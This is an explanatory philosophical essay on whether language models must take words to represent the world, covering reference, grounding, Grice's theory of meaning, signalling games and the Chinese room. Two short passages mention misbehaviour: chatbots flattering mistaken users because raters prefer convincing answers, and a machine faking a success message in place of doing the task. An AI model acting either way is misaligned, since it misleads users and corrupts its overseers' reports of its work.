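# Must an AI take words to be about the world in order to use them meaningfully?

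## Reference, aboutness and machines trained on text

"It is raining in Lima" is a string of twenty-one characters, counting the spaces, and a program can store it, copy it or search for it without regard to the weather. Each time somebody writes or says it, it is also an event with a cause. The person may have looked out of a window, wanted an excuse for being late, or needed an example for a grammar book. It is also a statement, true if it is raining in Lima and false if not.

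Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text and reply in fluent sentences. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether these systems use language meaningfully. They disagree partly about whether a machine must take a weather report from a Peruvian city to be about the weather there, or can treat it as one more input to predict and respond to.

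### The basic terms

Form is the observable side of language. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), count marks on a page, pixels, bytes and movements of the speech organs as form. A traveller who knows no Georgian can copy a Georgian street sign letter by letter, reproducing its form exactly without understanding what it means.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a form and the communicative intent behind it, so the meaning of a sentence lies in what a speaker wants to communicate. Many philosophers start instead from what a sentence expresses, whoever produces it. In *Intentionality*, Speaks (2007) sorts the philosophers' many terms into two families, reference and content.

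Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for, as between "Paris" and the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe it loosely as a way of hooking onto things, and note that a map of Paris arguably refers to the city too. Content is what an expression conveys about the things it refers to, and two expressions can share a reference but differ in content. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* uses "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which apply to exactly the same animals but describe them differently. An expression can also have content without referring to anything, as "Zeus" does. Some theorists explain content through conceptual role, which is a word's role in inference and its relations to other words. Someone who knows the word "car", for instance, can infer that whoever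 buys a car has bought a vehicle.

Words, thoughts and maps are about something. Philosophers call this property intentionality, and Speaks says its closest synonym is aboutness. A belief that the weather in South Bend is dreary has it, and so do the blue stripe that stands for a river on a map and the needle of a petrol gauge. The term has nothing special to do with intending to act, since a fear of rain is about something just as an intention to buy an umbrella is.

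Franz Brentano, who brought the term "intentionality" into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental phenomena have it and that nothing else does. But the sentences in a book are about things, and a book has no mind. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* sets out the natural reply, that these sentences are about things only because writers and readers interpret them. Such aboutness is called derived intentionality. Original intentionality, of which human thoughts are the standard example, does not depend on anyone else's interpretation. Most recent theorists think that something more basic must explain original intentionality, though they disagree about what. According to teleosemantics, one family of theories, a state represents whatever selection or training shaped it to carry information about.

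Coelho Mollo and Millière draw a similar distinction in a different place. They hold that the words a person utters have intrinsic meaning, even though that meaning comes from the speaker's beliefs and intentions, while letters that ants happen to trace in sand have only extrinsic meaning, given to them by an onlooker.

Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols or internal states to the things they are about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the grounding problem in 1990, building on the Chinese room, John Searle's story of a man who handles Chinese symbols by rule without understanding them. Harnad imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner can't connect any of them to the things they refer to. A child can make that connection when a parent points at a dog and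 says "dog".

Engineers and psychologists also use the word "grounding" for other connections, and Coelho Mollo and Millière count five in all. The word "dog" may connect to dogs, to the look and sound of dogs, to other words such as "pet" and "furry", to the way a conversation partner uses the word, or to entries in a database of facts about dogs. They argue that only the connection to dogs themselves, which they call referential grounding, solves Harnad's problem, because the others connect one representation to another without explaining how any of them comes to be about dogs. Harnad would have disagreed, since his own solution relied on the senses.

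### Three questions about one machine

When a chatbot prints "It is raining in Lima", does "Lima" refer to the city? Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, approach this question through a contrast adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants crossing the sand at a picnic leave a trail that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend who is taking a logic class sends the same words in a text message. The friend has said something false about Peano, because the proof was Gödel's, while the ants have said nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like the trail or the message, and they leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, likewise ask whether "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is meaningful and true when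 Claude produces it, and set aside whether Claude means by it that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

A separate question is whether the machine's internal states represent anything. A language model computes its output using long lists of numbers, and some pattern in those numbers might represent Lima, or rain. Coelho Mollo and Millière report broad agreement among philosophers of cognitive science that a representation must carry information about something, be used by the system because it carries that information, and be capable of being wrong. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because smoke cannot be wrong. They argue that some language models have states that meet these conditions, but they expressly do not conclude that the models understand language or know what they mean.

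One can also ask whether the machine treats the sentences it receives as representing the world or only as evidence. Read as evidence, a sentence is an event that makes other events more or less likely. If people write "It is raining in Lima" more often when it is raining there, the sentence raises the odds of rain, as dark clouds would, and the odds that the next sentence mentions an umbrella. Read as a representation, the sentence means that it is raining in Lima, so it is true or false depending on the weather there. The difference shows when the sentence appears in a phrasebook, where it is worthless as evidence about today's weather but still means that it is raining in Lima. A reader who understands it knows what the weather would have to be for it to be true.

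Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, notes that "having semantics" can mean producing words with content, having internal states with content, or understanding words with content. Debates about AI often confuse these senses, though a single system can have semantics in one sense and not another. A photocopied weather report contains words that refer to Lima, but nothing inside the photocopier represents rain. A dog presumably has internal states about walks, and it runs to the door when it hears "walk". But it does the same when it hears its lead jingle, and nothing in its behaviour shows that it takes either sound to be something that could be false. Understanding words probably does depend to some extent on having internal states with content, since it is hard to see how a system could take "Lima" to stand for a city if nothing inside the system represented the city.

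### How developers train a language model

Training starts with next-token prediction. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token.

Suppose the text is "It is raining in Lima" and the model, given the first four words, assigns "Lima" a probability of 0.02. The training program calculates a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 3.9. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical settings that determine its output, to make "Lima" more probable in that context and other tokens less so. At a probability of 0.03, the penalty would be about 3.5. The largest models have well over a hundred billion parameters, and the program repeats the adjustment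 across hundreds of billions of words or more.

The penalty depends only on which token came next in the text, so a false weather report trains the model in the same way as a true one. Søgaard compares the task to the cloze test, introduced in 1953 by the educational psychologist Wilson L. Taylor, in which pupils fill in a missing word. A pupil with a perfect memory could pass by recalling the original text, but a language model can memorise only a small fraction of its training text, so it has to learn regularities that help it guess. For example, words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "Lima" should be closer to "Quito" than to "umbrella".

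A model at this stage is good at continuing a text but unreliable at answering questions. Developers therefore ask people to compare alternative answers and mark the one they prefer. They train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the language model further towards answers that the second model scores highly. The state of the world can now affect training, because a rater who knows that Lima is dry today can mark down an answer that reports rain. The effect is uneven, however. As Stone and Stojnić point out, raters without expertise often prefer a convincing answer that supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints the user, and chatbots' notorious flattery seems to be a side effect.

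Developers then train the model on tasks whose outcome a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes a program that must pass a set of tests, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. A persuasive wrong answer receives no reward if the check is sound.

The leading models of 2026 take images as well as text, and they use tools to search the web, run programs and operate other software. A model with a search tool can look up the weather in Lima and compare the result with what a user has written. "Text only" therefore describes older systems and an idealised case. Bender and Koller's best-known claim is about that case. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. Models that process pictures encode them as vectors in the same space as words, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue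 that a vector for a picture needs a connection to the world as much as a vector for a word does. In their view, neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The idea that a machine must take words to be about the world has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that no system uses language meaningfully unless it takes words to represent the world. The weak version is that systems that take words this way can do things with language that other systems cannot.

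A single clear counterexample would refute the strong claim. For example, the claim would be false if toddlers who successfully ask for milk do not treat words as standing for things, and if asking for milk is a meaningful use of language. Support for the claim would have to come largely from argument. One such argument would show that asserting, denying, lying and asking all involve treating sentences as true or false of something, so little language use would remain without such treatment.

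Whether the strong claim holds depends largely on what "meaningfully" means. Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar", which a chatbot's output can clear with no mind or intention behind it. If they are right, and using language meaningfully only requires producing sentences that have meaning, the strong claim is false. If it also requires the speaker to understand those sentences, their view doesn't count against the claim, since they don't assume that chatbots understand anything. If meaningful use is defined to include taking words as representing, the claim is true by definition and no experiment could bear on it.

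The weak claim is about abilities, so experiments can bear on it directly. The ideal test would compare two systems with the same training data and the same size, only one of which takes words as representing. In a suitable task, a user might write that it is raining in Lima while a live camera shows dry streets. The system would have to conclude that the sentence is false while keeping track of its content and the fact that somebody wrote it. If only the system that takes words as representing could do this, the weak claim would gain support. It would lose support if a system limited to the evidential reading did equally well on this task and every other that researchers could devise. The difficulty is telling the two systems apart without relying on the task, perhaps by examining their internal states. Otherwise, success at the task would define taking words as representing, when it is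 supposed to be evidence of it.

Either claim could be true without the other. Taking words as representing might bring advantages even if simpler systems also use language meaningfully in a more limited way. If a machine matched human speakers sentence for sentence without taking words as representing, that would count heavily against the weak claim, but a defender of the strong claim could still deny that the machine used any of those sentences meaningfully.

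## The argument that words are data about something else

The weak and strong claims share most of one argument. Its five premises combine ideas from philosophers of language, game theorists and AI researchers.

1. What a sentence means is different from what its occurrence makes likely.
2. A purely evidential reader keeps track only of what a sentence's occurrence makes likely.
3. Recognising a lie, correcting a mistake, following a quotation or a novel, understanding a new sentence and telling a statement from a command all depend on what sentences mean.
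4. Nothing that a purely evidential reader keeps track of can stand in for meaning in these tasks.
5. No system uses language meaningfully unless it can do these tasks.

If premises 1 to 4 are true, then so is the weak claim that a system that takes sentences as representing the world can do things a purely evidential reader cannot. The strong claim also needs premise 5. Premise 2 only defines a term, so it leaves open whether any actual machine is a purely evidential reader.

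### Smoke, spots and bus bells

Smoke means fire, and three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) argued that "mean" stands for a different relation in each of these kinds of case. He called the relation in "Those spots mean measles" natural meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* explains it as natural indication, which involves some kind of causal connection, as between fire and smoke. Words, bus bells and many gestures have what Grice called non-natural meaning.

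Several tests separate the two kinds of meaning. Nobody can sensibly say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles", because without measles the spots didn't mean measles. But a passenger can say that three rings mean the bus is full and add that it isn't, because the conductor has made a mistake. The conductor means something by the rings, while nobody means anything by the spots. Only the meaning of the rings can go in quotation marks ("the bus is full").

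Grice's last test shows that a single event can have both kinds of meaning. The remark about measles can be rephrased as "The fact that he has those spots means that he has measles." The remark about the bell can't be rephrased this way, because "The fact that the bell has rung three times means that the bus is full" treats the ringing as a sign of a full bus. A careless conductor could make that sentence false by ringing three times when the bus isn't full, but the three rings would still mean "the bus is full".

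Evidence is weaker than natural meaning because it makes something likely without guaranteeing it. If spots mean measles, the patient has measles, whereas dark clouds make rain likely but sometimes pass without any. But spots and clouds, like smoke, cannot be false.

A listener can have beliefs about what a report means and beliefs about what it implies, in the everyday sense of what it gives reason to expect. When a colleague says on the phone that it is raining, the remark implies that the colleague is awake, speaks English and has a working phone, but it doesn't mean any of those things. One proposed design for a language-learning machine gives each kind of belief its own form of statement.

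Grice used cases like this against the philosopher C. L. Stevenson's view that a sign's meaning is roughly its tendency to produce a certain attitude in an audience. People who see a man put on a tail coat will conclude that he is going to a dance, but putting on the coat does not mean that he is going to one in the way a sentence would. Telling someone that Jones is an athlete tends to make them believe that Jones is tall, but "athlete" does not mean someone tall. Speakers can also cancel what they merely imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes someone who seems to hint at a doubt about whether they really see something red, then adds that they didn't mean to imply any doubt. This removes the hint without changing what the original sentence means.

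### A rain report in numbers

Suppose it rains on three days in ten in a certain town, and a reporter there phones in a daily report. On rainy days the reporter says "rain" with probability 0.9, and on dry days with probability 0.1. The rest of the time the reporter says "dry". A listener who hears "rain" can work out the probability that it is raining with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

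P(rain | "rain") = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

Over 1,000 days, the listener would hear "rain" on about 270 rainy days and 70 dry ones. A program can compute the same 0.79 from a record of how often the sound occurs in each kind of weather, without treating "rain" as meaning anything. The calculation would be the same for a frog that croaked with those frequencies.

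Now swap the two probabilities, so that the reporter says "rain" on one rainy day in ten and on nine dry days in ten:

P(rain | "rain") = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.03 / 0.66 ≈ 0.045

"Rain" has become strong evidence of a dry day. The word still means rain, so on about 630 days in 1,000 the reporter says it is raining when it is not. A listener who knows the reporter's habits can use these reports well, by leaving the umbrella at home, without believing them.

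However, we cannot tell from the numbers alone that the reporter is lying, because they would be the same for an honest reporter whose language used "rain" to mean dry weather. Davis (2020), in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, raises the same problem with a speaker who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time. A child might conclude that "dog" means dog and the speaker sometimes lies, that it means a mixture of dogs and trees, or even that it means tree and the speaker usually lies. So the swapped example supports premise 1 only if something outside this reporter's record settles what "rain" means, and the obvious candidate is how everybody else in town uses the word.

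### How a signal can be false

Philosophers have worked on this problem using signalling games, which David Lewis introduced in 1969. In *Propositional content in signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2019) describe a husband who phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where they plan to meet. Only she can see the weather. He brings an umbrella if she says "rain", and both are better off if he gets it right. In the basic game, neither player knows in advance what the signals mean. Players who repeat the game and do more of what has worked can settle into a stable pattern in which one signal goes with rain and another with sunshine.

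In a 2010 book, Brian Skyrms proposed that the information in a signal is a list showing how much the signal raises or lowers the probability of each state of the world. Birch explains in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that each number in the list comes from dividing the state's probability given the signal by its probability beforehand, then taking the base-2 logarithm of the result. The original rain reporter's "rain" has values of about +1.40 for rain and −1.77 for dry weather. The swapped reporter's "rain" has values of about −2.72 and +0.45.

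Skyrms then suggested that a signal's propositional content is that one of the states it has not ruled out obtains. On that proposal, "rain" from the original reporter means only that it is either raining or dry, because the signal never reduces the probability of either to zero. From a perfect reporter, who never says "rain" on a dry day, it means that it is raining. But Birch gives a short proof that no signal can be false on this account. Skyrms identifies probabilities with actual frequencies, so "rain" excludes dry weather only if the reporter never says it on a dry day, which is exactly what the reporter would have to do for "rain" to be false. The perfect reporter's first "rain" on a dry day would therefore change the signal's meaning to "either raining or dry", which would be true.

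Animals raise the same difficulty. Vervet monkeys have a special alarm call for leopards and occasionally give it when they see a cheetah. Biologists want to call this an error, but the statistics fit just as well if the call means "leopard or cheetah", in which case the monkey is correct both times.

Birch's solution is to define a signal's content as the information it would carry in the nearest stable arrangement where each state has its own signal. This allows for occasional mistakes, so the original reporter's "rain" means rain. It works less well for the swapped reporter. If the listener has adjusted to the reporter's habits and nobody else uses the word, the nearest such arrangement is probably the one in which "rain" means dry.

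Skyrms and Barrett also reject Skyrms's earlier view that a signal's content is the information it carries. They argue instead that a signal gets its meaning from the occasions on which speaker and listener want the same thing. "Wolf" gets its meaning from villagers who warn one another about wolves, and the boy who cries wolf for fun does not change it, however often he does it. The same rule explains why biologists call some animal signals deceptive, even though most alarm calls in some species are false. They describe experiments in which subordinate capuchin monkeys gave urgent predator calls near platforms baited with banana, and the dominant monkeys fled about 40% of the time. If the call meant "there is a predator or I want your banana", it would be true every time, so it would not be deceptive.

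Their account supports premise 1, because it allows a reporter to say "rain" mostly on dry days and be wrong on each of them. But a defender of the evidential reading could also use it, since it still builds meaning out of correlations, though only those on selected occasions. Selecting the occasions is hard because it requires knowing which speakers share their listeners' interests, and a table of sounds and weather does not contain that information. The rule is also hard to apply to a sentence such as "Our interests conflict", which people mostly have reason to use when their interests do conflict.

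### Lies, corrections, stories and new sentences

To see how much of ordinary language use could be rebuilt from probabilities alone, Davis begins with a definition of deception that mentions neither beliefs nor meanings. A signal is deceptive if it benefits the sender and lowers the probability the receiver gives to the true state. In an invented example, a firefly approaches a spot that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash. When a mutant predator copies the flash, the approaching firefly is sure that it has found a mate, and the predator eats it.

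Over many generations the prey may adapt. If mates and predators both flash, a flash now indicates a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. The predator's flash raises the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3, which makes the prey's estimate more accurate, so by the definition the flash is no longer deceptive. Davis reports that some philosophers accept this result.

A commenter on Davis's essay points out that lies can still work on people who expect some lying. Suppose 49 good people and 49 evil people tell the truth, and two evil people lie. Someone who answers "yes" to "Are you good?" is then good with probability 49/51, or about 0.96. An evil liar who says "yes" makes the listener's estimate far less accurate, so the answer is deceptive under Davis's definition. The definition therefore covers a good deal of lying without mentioning meaning.

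However, it misses the lies of the swapped rain reporter. When that reporter says "rain" on a dry day, a listener who knows the pattern raises the probability of dry weather from 0.7 to about 0.95. This brings the listener closer to the truth, yet the reporter has lied, or at least tried to. To recognise the attempt, the listener must compare what the sentence means with what the reporter believes, whereas recognising an honest mistake requires comparing what the sentence means with the weather. The table of frequencies records both the lie and the mistake only as "rain" on a dry day.

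Corrections are even harder to reconstruct this way. "That's false" can follow any statement, and what a listener can infer from it depends entirely on that statement. After "It is raining", it is evidence of dry weather, and after "The shop has closed", it is evidence that the shop is open. There are far too many pairs of remarks for a reader to learn the effect of each one separately in practice. A general rule would reverse the meaning of the previous statement, so a reader who used it would already be keeping track of meaning.

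A sentence in a quotation, a novel or a phrasebook keeps its meaning but is no longer evidence for what it says. If a novel opens with rain in Lima, the probability of rain in Lima today doesn't change, but the reader still expects wet streets in the next paragraph and would notice if a character lit a bonfire outdoors. A system that predicts text can learn these expectations as facts about novels, so fiction alone does not refute the view that words are data about something else. But it would be inefficient to learn what rain does in novels and what it does in weather reports as two unrelated subjects, since they share the meaning of "It is raining."

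New sentences pose a different problem. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the standard set-up, in which the receiver learns what each signal means from rewards over repeated rounds. A signal that nobody has sent before has no record to learn from. Yet an English speaker who reads "There is a purple canoe on the cathedral roof" knows at once what to look for. A reader who treats words as evidence would have to work out the sentence's effect from the effects of its words and their order. Language models plainly do something like this, because they continue sentences that nobody has written before. If a model uses a rule that derives the situation a new sentence describes from the sentence's parts, that rule is a theory of what sentences mean, however the model came to have it. The rule may not be such a theory if it yields only the likely next words, and finding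 out which kind of rule a model uses requires evidence about the model itself.

### Statements and commands

"You are taking an umbrella" and "Take an umbrella" concern the same event, but they fail in different ways. If the listener leaves without an umbrella, the statement is false and the speaker should withdraw it. The listener has disobeyed the command, which is not false, and must go back for the umbrella to put things right. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Statements are supposed to fit the world, while commands are supposed to get someone to make the world fit them.

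A reader who treats words only as evidence can record what tends to follow each sentence. "Take an umbrella" is evidence that it will rain and that somebody will carry an umbrella. Skyrms and Barrett likewise note that a signal often carries information about both the state the sender sees and the act the receiver will perform. But predicting that people usually obey is different from obeying, and the difference matters for a machine that follows instructions. A machine that aims only for the message "You did what we wanted" to appear can do as well by typing the message itself.

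In *Working notes on language and the representation of meaning*, the AI researcher Jacob Andreas tries to include both directions of fit by treating a listener as an agent who estimates how likely various futures are and how good they would be. "I will eat truffles tomorrow" raises the probability of futures in which the speaker eats truffles. "You must buy truffles tomorrow" raises the value of futures in which the listener buys them. On this scheme, a sentence's meaning has three parts: the type of change (to probability or to value), a condition that picks out certain sequences of events, and the size of the change.

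Andreas opposes the idea of sentence meanings that are independent of speakers and listeners, and his notes open with the slogan that all meaning is use. Yet the condition in the middle of his scheme works much like an ordinary sentence meaning. It specifies what would have to happen for the statement to come true, or for the listener to obey the command. Without it, the scheme could not show what "You will buy truffles" and "You must buy truffles" have in common.

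Grice also extended his account to commands. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving. Only the wave has non-natural meaning, because it works by getting the driver to recognise what the policeman wants. Grice added that this recognition must give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause one. He imagined a person who blushes whenever he recognises a certain grunt as a request to blush. Grice denied that the grunt means anything, since the person has no control over blushing. By that standard, a machine has not understood an order if it halts at the sound of "stop" as automatically as it would at the press of a switch.

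### Would a good predictor need to know what speakers mean?

The best reply to the argument accepts that meaning differs from evidence but holds that a good predictor would still capture meaning. Speakers choose their words according to what they believe, what they want and what the words mean. A system that predicts speech well enough would therefore model all three, so reading words very well as evidence would include reading them as representations of the world.

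The rain reporter shows why such a model would pay. Let *a* be the probability that the reporter's belief about the weather is correct, and *h* the probability that the reporter says what he or she believes. The reporter can say "rain" on a rainy day by being right and honest, or by being wrong and lying:

P("rain" | rain) = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

An honest reporter with poor eyesight (*a* = 0.9, *h* = 1) and a sharp-eyed reporter who lies one day in ten (*a* = 1, *h* = 0.9) both say "rain" with the original probability of 0.9 on rainy days and 0.1 on dry days. A listener therefore cannot use a table of past reports to tell them apart. If both reporters get perfect glasses, the honest one's "rain" makes rain certain, while the liar's still leaves the probability of rain at 0.79. Only a listener with separate estimates of *a* and *h* could have predicted this difference.

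*h* is the probability that what the reporter says matches what the reporter believes. This makes sense only if the report has content that can match or fail to match a belief. The listener also needs to know which code the reporter uses, because a habitual liar and an honest speaker of a language in which "rain" means "dry" have the same record but will behave differently once the liar no longer benefits from lying. Andreas lists similar ways in which asking a stranger for the time can fail: the stranger may not know the language, may be a sociopath, or may have a broken watch. In his view, nobody can understand language without a model of the speaker's beliefs and values.

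Grice's discussion of pictures supports the same conclusion. A photograph of Mr Y being overly familiar with Mr X's wife will make Mr X suspicious even if he finds it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will do so only if Mr X thinks the artist was telling him something and not just doodling. Words are like the drawing in that much of their value as evidence depends on the listener first treating them as an attempt to convey something.

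A model of this sort does not have to consist of sentences in the head. In *Two Hot Takes about Quine*, Steiner (2023) criticises the philosopher W. V. Quine for treating thought as the manipulation of sentence-like states and a child's language learning as almost entirely a matter of rewarded responses. The essay does not discuss whether a machine must take words to be about the world, but it suggests that researchers who look for a representational reading inside a machine should not expect to find an inner copy of the sentence.

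The reply seriously challenges the view that prediction and representation exclude each other. It hardly undermines the weak claim, because it explains a good predictor's success by saying that the predictor takes sentences to have content. It does not establish that real systems become such predictors. Being "good enough" may require far more data or computation than a given system has, and a less demanding set of correlations might do nearly as well on the texts the system processes.

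A system can model speakers without taking their words to be about the world. A novelist keeps track of what each character says and believes about the weather without supposing that the weather is real. A system trained only to continue texts could treat every speaker this way. It would represent a reporter as saying that it is raining, and perhaps as lying, without representing whether it is raining.

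### Is a model of text a model of the world?

A second reply would close this gap in one step. The pseudonymous essayist Philosophy Bear (2022) quotes a compact version of it. Modelling is transitive: if X is a model of Y and Y is a model of Z, then X is a model of Z. Language is a model of reality. For example, "dogs are mammals" appears more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a model of language, so it is also a model of reality.

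Philosophy Bear's 2019 essay uses chess as an example. Someone trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on chess games written in standard notation, though it had never seen a chessboard. The rules of chess limit which sequences of moves occur, so a system that masters the sequences has in effect learned something about the game. Philosophy Bear concedes that ordinary language is tied to the world much more loosely than chess notation is to chess, and that strictly only true sentences mirror the world, but holds that most things people say are at least roughly true.

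The second step, that language is a model of reality, needs care because how often people write something also depends on what they find worth mentioning. Writers are more likely to mention that a sheep is black than that it is white, so simply counting mentions could give the wrong idea of a flock. A system can correct for this only if it learns something about why people write what they do, which again requires modelling speakers.

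Representation in the ordinary sense is not transitive. A library's index card represents an atlas, and the atlas represents Peru, but the card does not represent Peru. The argument works better for isomorphism, an exact match of structure in which every part and relation in one thing corresponds to one in the other. If text is isomorphic to the world and a model is isomorphic to text, the model is isomorphic to the world. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* explains why many philosophers of science deny that isomorphism amounts to representation. Isomorphism runs in both directions, so if it amounted to representation, the world would represent GPT-3 as much as GPT-3 represented the world. Isomorphism can also arise by chance. If someone scribbled an equation that happened to match how fast a species of fish breeds as the water warms, it would be odd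 to say that the scribble represents the fish.

These objections do not all apply equally to language models. People wrote much of the text in response to the world, so the match between the two is not accidental. In *Scientific Representation*, Suárez (2003) opposes reducing representation to similarity or isomorphism but still counts both as common means by which people represent things. *Representation and similarity* goes further and argues that Suárez has not refuted the intuition that scientific representation involves similarity.

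Whether modelling is transitive may depend on one's theory of representation. Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, contrasts theories that emphasise objective relations, such as isomorphism, with theories that emphasise what people do with a representation. If an exact match of structure is enough for representation, the argument works. If it matters how someone uses the model, a person who uses it to predict text may not be using it to represent the world.

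Even a successful transitivity argument would show that a language model contains a usable model of the world, not whether it treats an incoming sentence as a claim about that world. A map of the London Underground matches the structure of the railway, and passengers use it to work out where to change trains, but the map does not take anything to be about London. A system does need a model of the world to treat sentences as claims about it, since it cannot check a report of rain against its picture of the weather unless it has one.

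### What the strong claim needs

The weak claim depends mainly on premise 4, that nothing else can stand in for meaning. Premise 1 has good support from Grice's tests and from signals that are usually false, and the cases of lying and correction make premise 3 hard to deny. Premise 4 is less secure, because probabilities alone account for some lies, and text prediction alone accounts for some of what readers do with fiction. For corrections and reliably dishonest speakers, every substitute considered here includes what the sentence means. That is good evidence for the weak claim but not proof, since someone may still find a substitute that doesn't include meaning.

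Premise 5 is much more doubtful. A toddler who says "dog" when a dog walks past cannot follow a quotation or a novel, but few people would deny that the toddler is using the word meaningfully. A defender of the strong claim could answer that the toddler does take "dog" to stand for dogs. That may be right, but it replaces premise 5 with the premise that every meaningful use of a word, however simple, involves taking the word to represent something. The list of difficult tasks does not support this new premise, because it shows only what the more demanding uses of language require.

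Grice's theory supports the argument better. He held that, roughly, a person means something by an utterance if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. A speaker with such an intention must have the effect in mind, whether they want the audience to believe something about the weather or to fetch an umbrella. Anyone who accepts the definition therefore has reason to think that meaning something always involves representing something. But the definition requires very young speakers to have complicated intentions, and Grice admitted that it fits some cases badly. He was inclined to say that a red traffic light means that the traffic is to stop, but thought it very unnatural to say that anybody, such as the local authority, meant this by the change of lights.

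## What can be learned from text alone: thought experiments and proofs

People in the rain reporter's town can learn which words go with which weather by looking out of the window. A system trained only on text can learn only how words go together. Since 1980, philosophers and linguists have devised thought experiments meant to show that such a system would never learn what any words mean. More recently, computer scientists have proved theorems about how much a learner could recover from text, some discouraging and some encouraging.

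### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the characters by their shapes and follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but Searle doesn't understand a word.

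A computer running a program also matches shapes and follows rules. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself to give a machine intentionality, but he left open the possibility that a machine could have it. In his view, brains produce intentionality through their causal powers, and an artificial mind would have to duplicate those powers as well as run a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that his target was functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, not the material that plays the role.

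According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rule book and boxes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* also reports his objection that the reply would imply minds are everywhere, since somebody could describe even a stomach as processing information.

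Searle's answer assumes that a person must understand whatever a system inside that person understands, which is doubtful. Suppose someone who has never heard of chess memorises a chess program as a long list of operations on numbers and carries them out mentally. The resulting numbers encode strong moves, although the person cannot play chess and doesn't know that a game is going on. Similarly, the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the system inside him understands it.

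According to the robot reply, the problem is the room's isolation. If the computer sat inside a robot with cameras, microphones and limbs, its symbols would be causally connected to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the computer inside the robot is just another Chinese room. Signals from the camera reach the man as further characters, or "just more Chinese", as quoted in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025). *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) describes this as Searle's answer to every objection, since he treats whatever his critics add to the room as more of the same. He also imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people who handle symbols by rule, and denied that the people or the gym would understand Chinese.

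Searle's answer to the robot reply shows that the man would not learn what the characters mean, but not that the characters refer to nothing. On a causal theory of reference, a character that the camera regularly produces when a dog is in front of it might refer to dogs, whether or not the man knows it. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* draws a more modest conclusion from the room than Searle did, namely that his opponents have to explain how a system can understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not.

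### Learning a language from a dictionary

Searle's argument applies to any program, whatever its training or sensors. Harnad's dictionary learner, who has nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, is closer to a system trained on text. The learner must have no first language, as *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) makes explicit. An English speaker could try to decode the dictionary using knowledge of what people generally talk about.

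*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) restates the problem in terms of graph theory, the mathematics of networks. If a dictionary defines every word it uses, its definitions must contain circles. Here is a dictionary with four entries, for a learner who already knows "not":

- young: not old
- old: not young
- foal: young horse
- horse: old foal

Someone who knows none of the four words cannot learn any of them from the dictionary. Someone who has learned "young" and "horse" in some other way can work out that "old" means not young and that a foal is a young horse. Knowing two words is therefore enough to learn the rest, provided one comes from each circle. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words people would have to learn by other means before a real dictionary could teach them the rest, and suggests that they probably learn those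 first words through direct sensory experience and action. On this view, only some words need direct contact with the world.

Harnad proposed a way to make that contact. As *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) explains, he thought meaning requires two kinds of representation that are not symbols. One kind preserves how things look, sound or feel, and the other picks out the features that all members of a category share. A child who has connected "horse" and "stripes" to the world in this way could then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Harnad, unlike Searle, criticized only AI systems built from symbols and rules, and hoped to solve the problem by joining such systems to neural networks.

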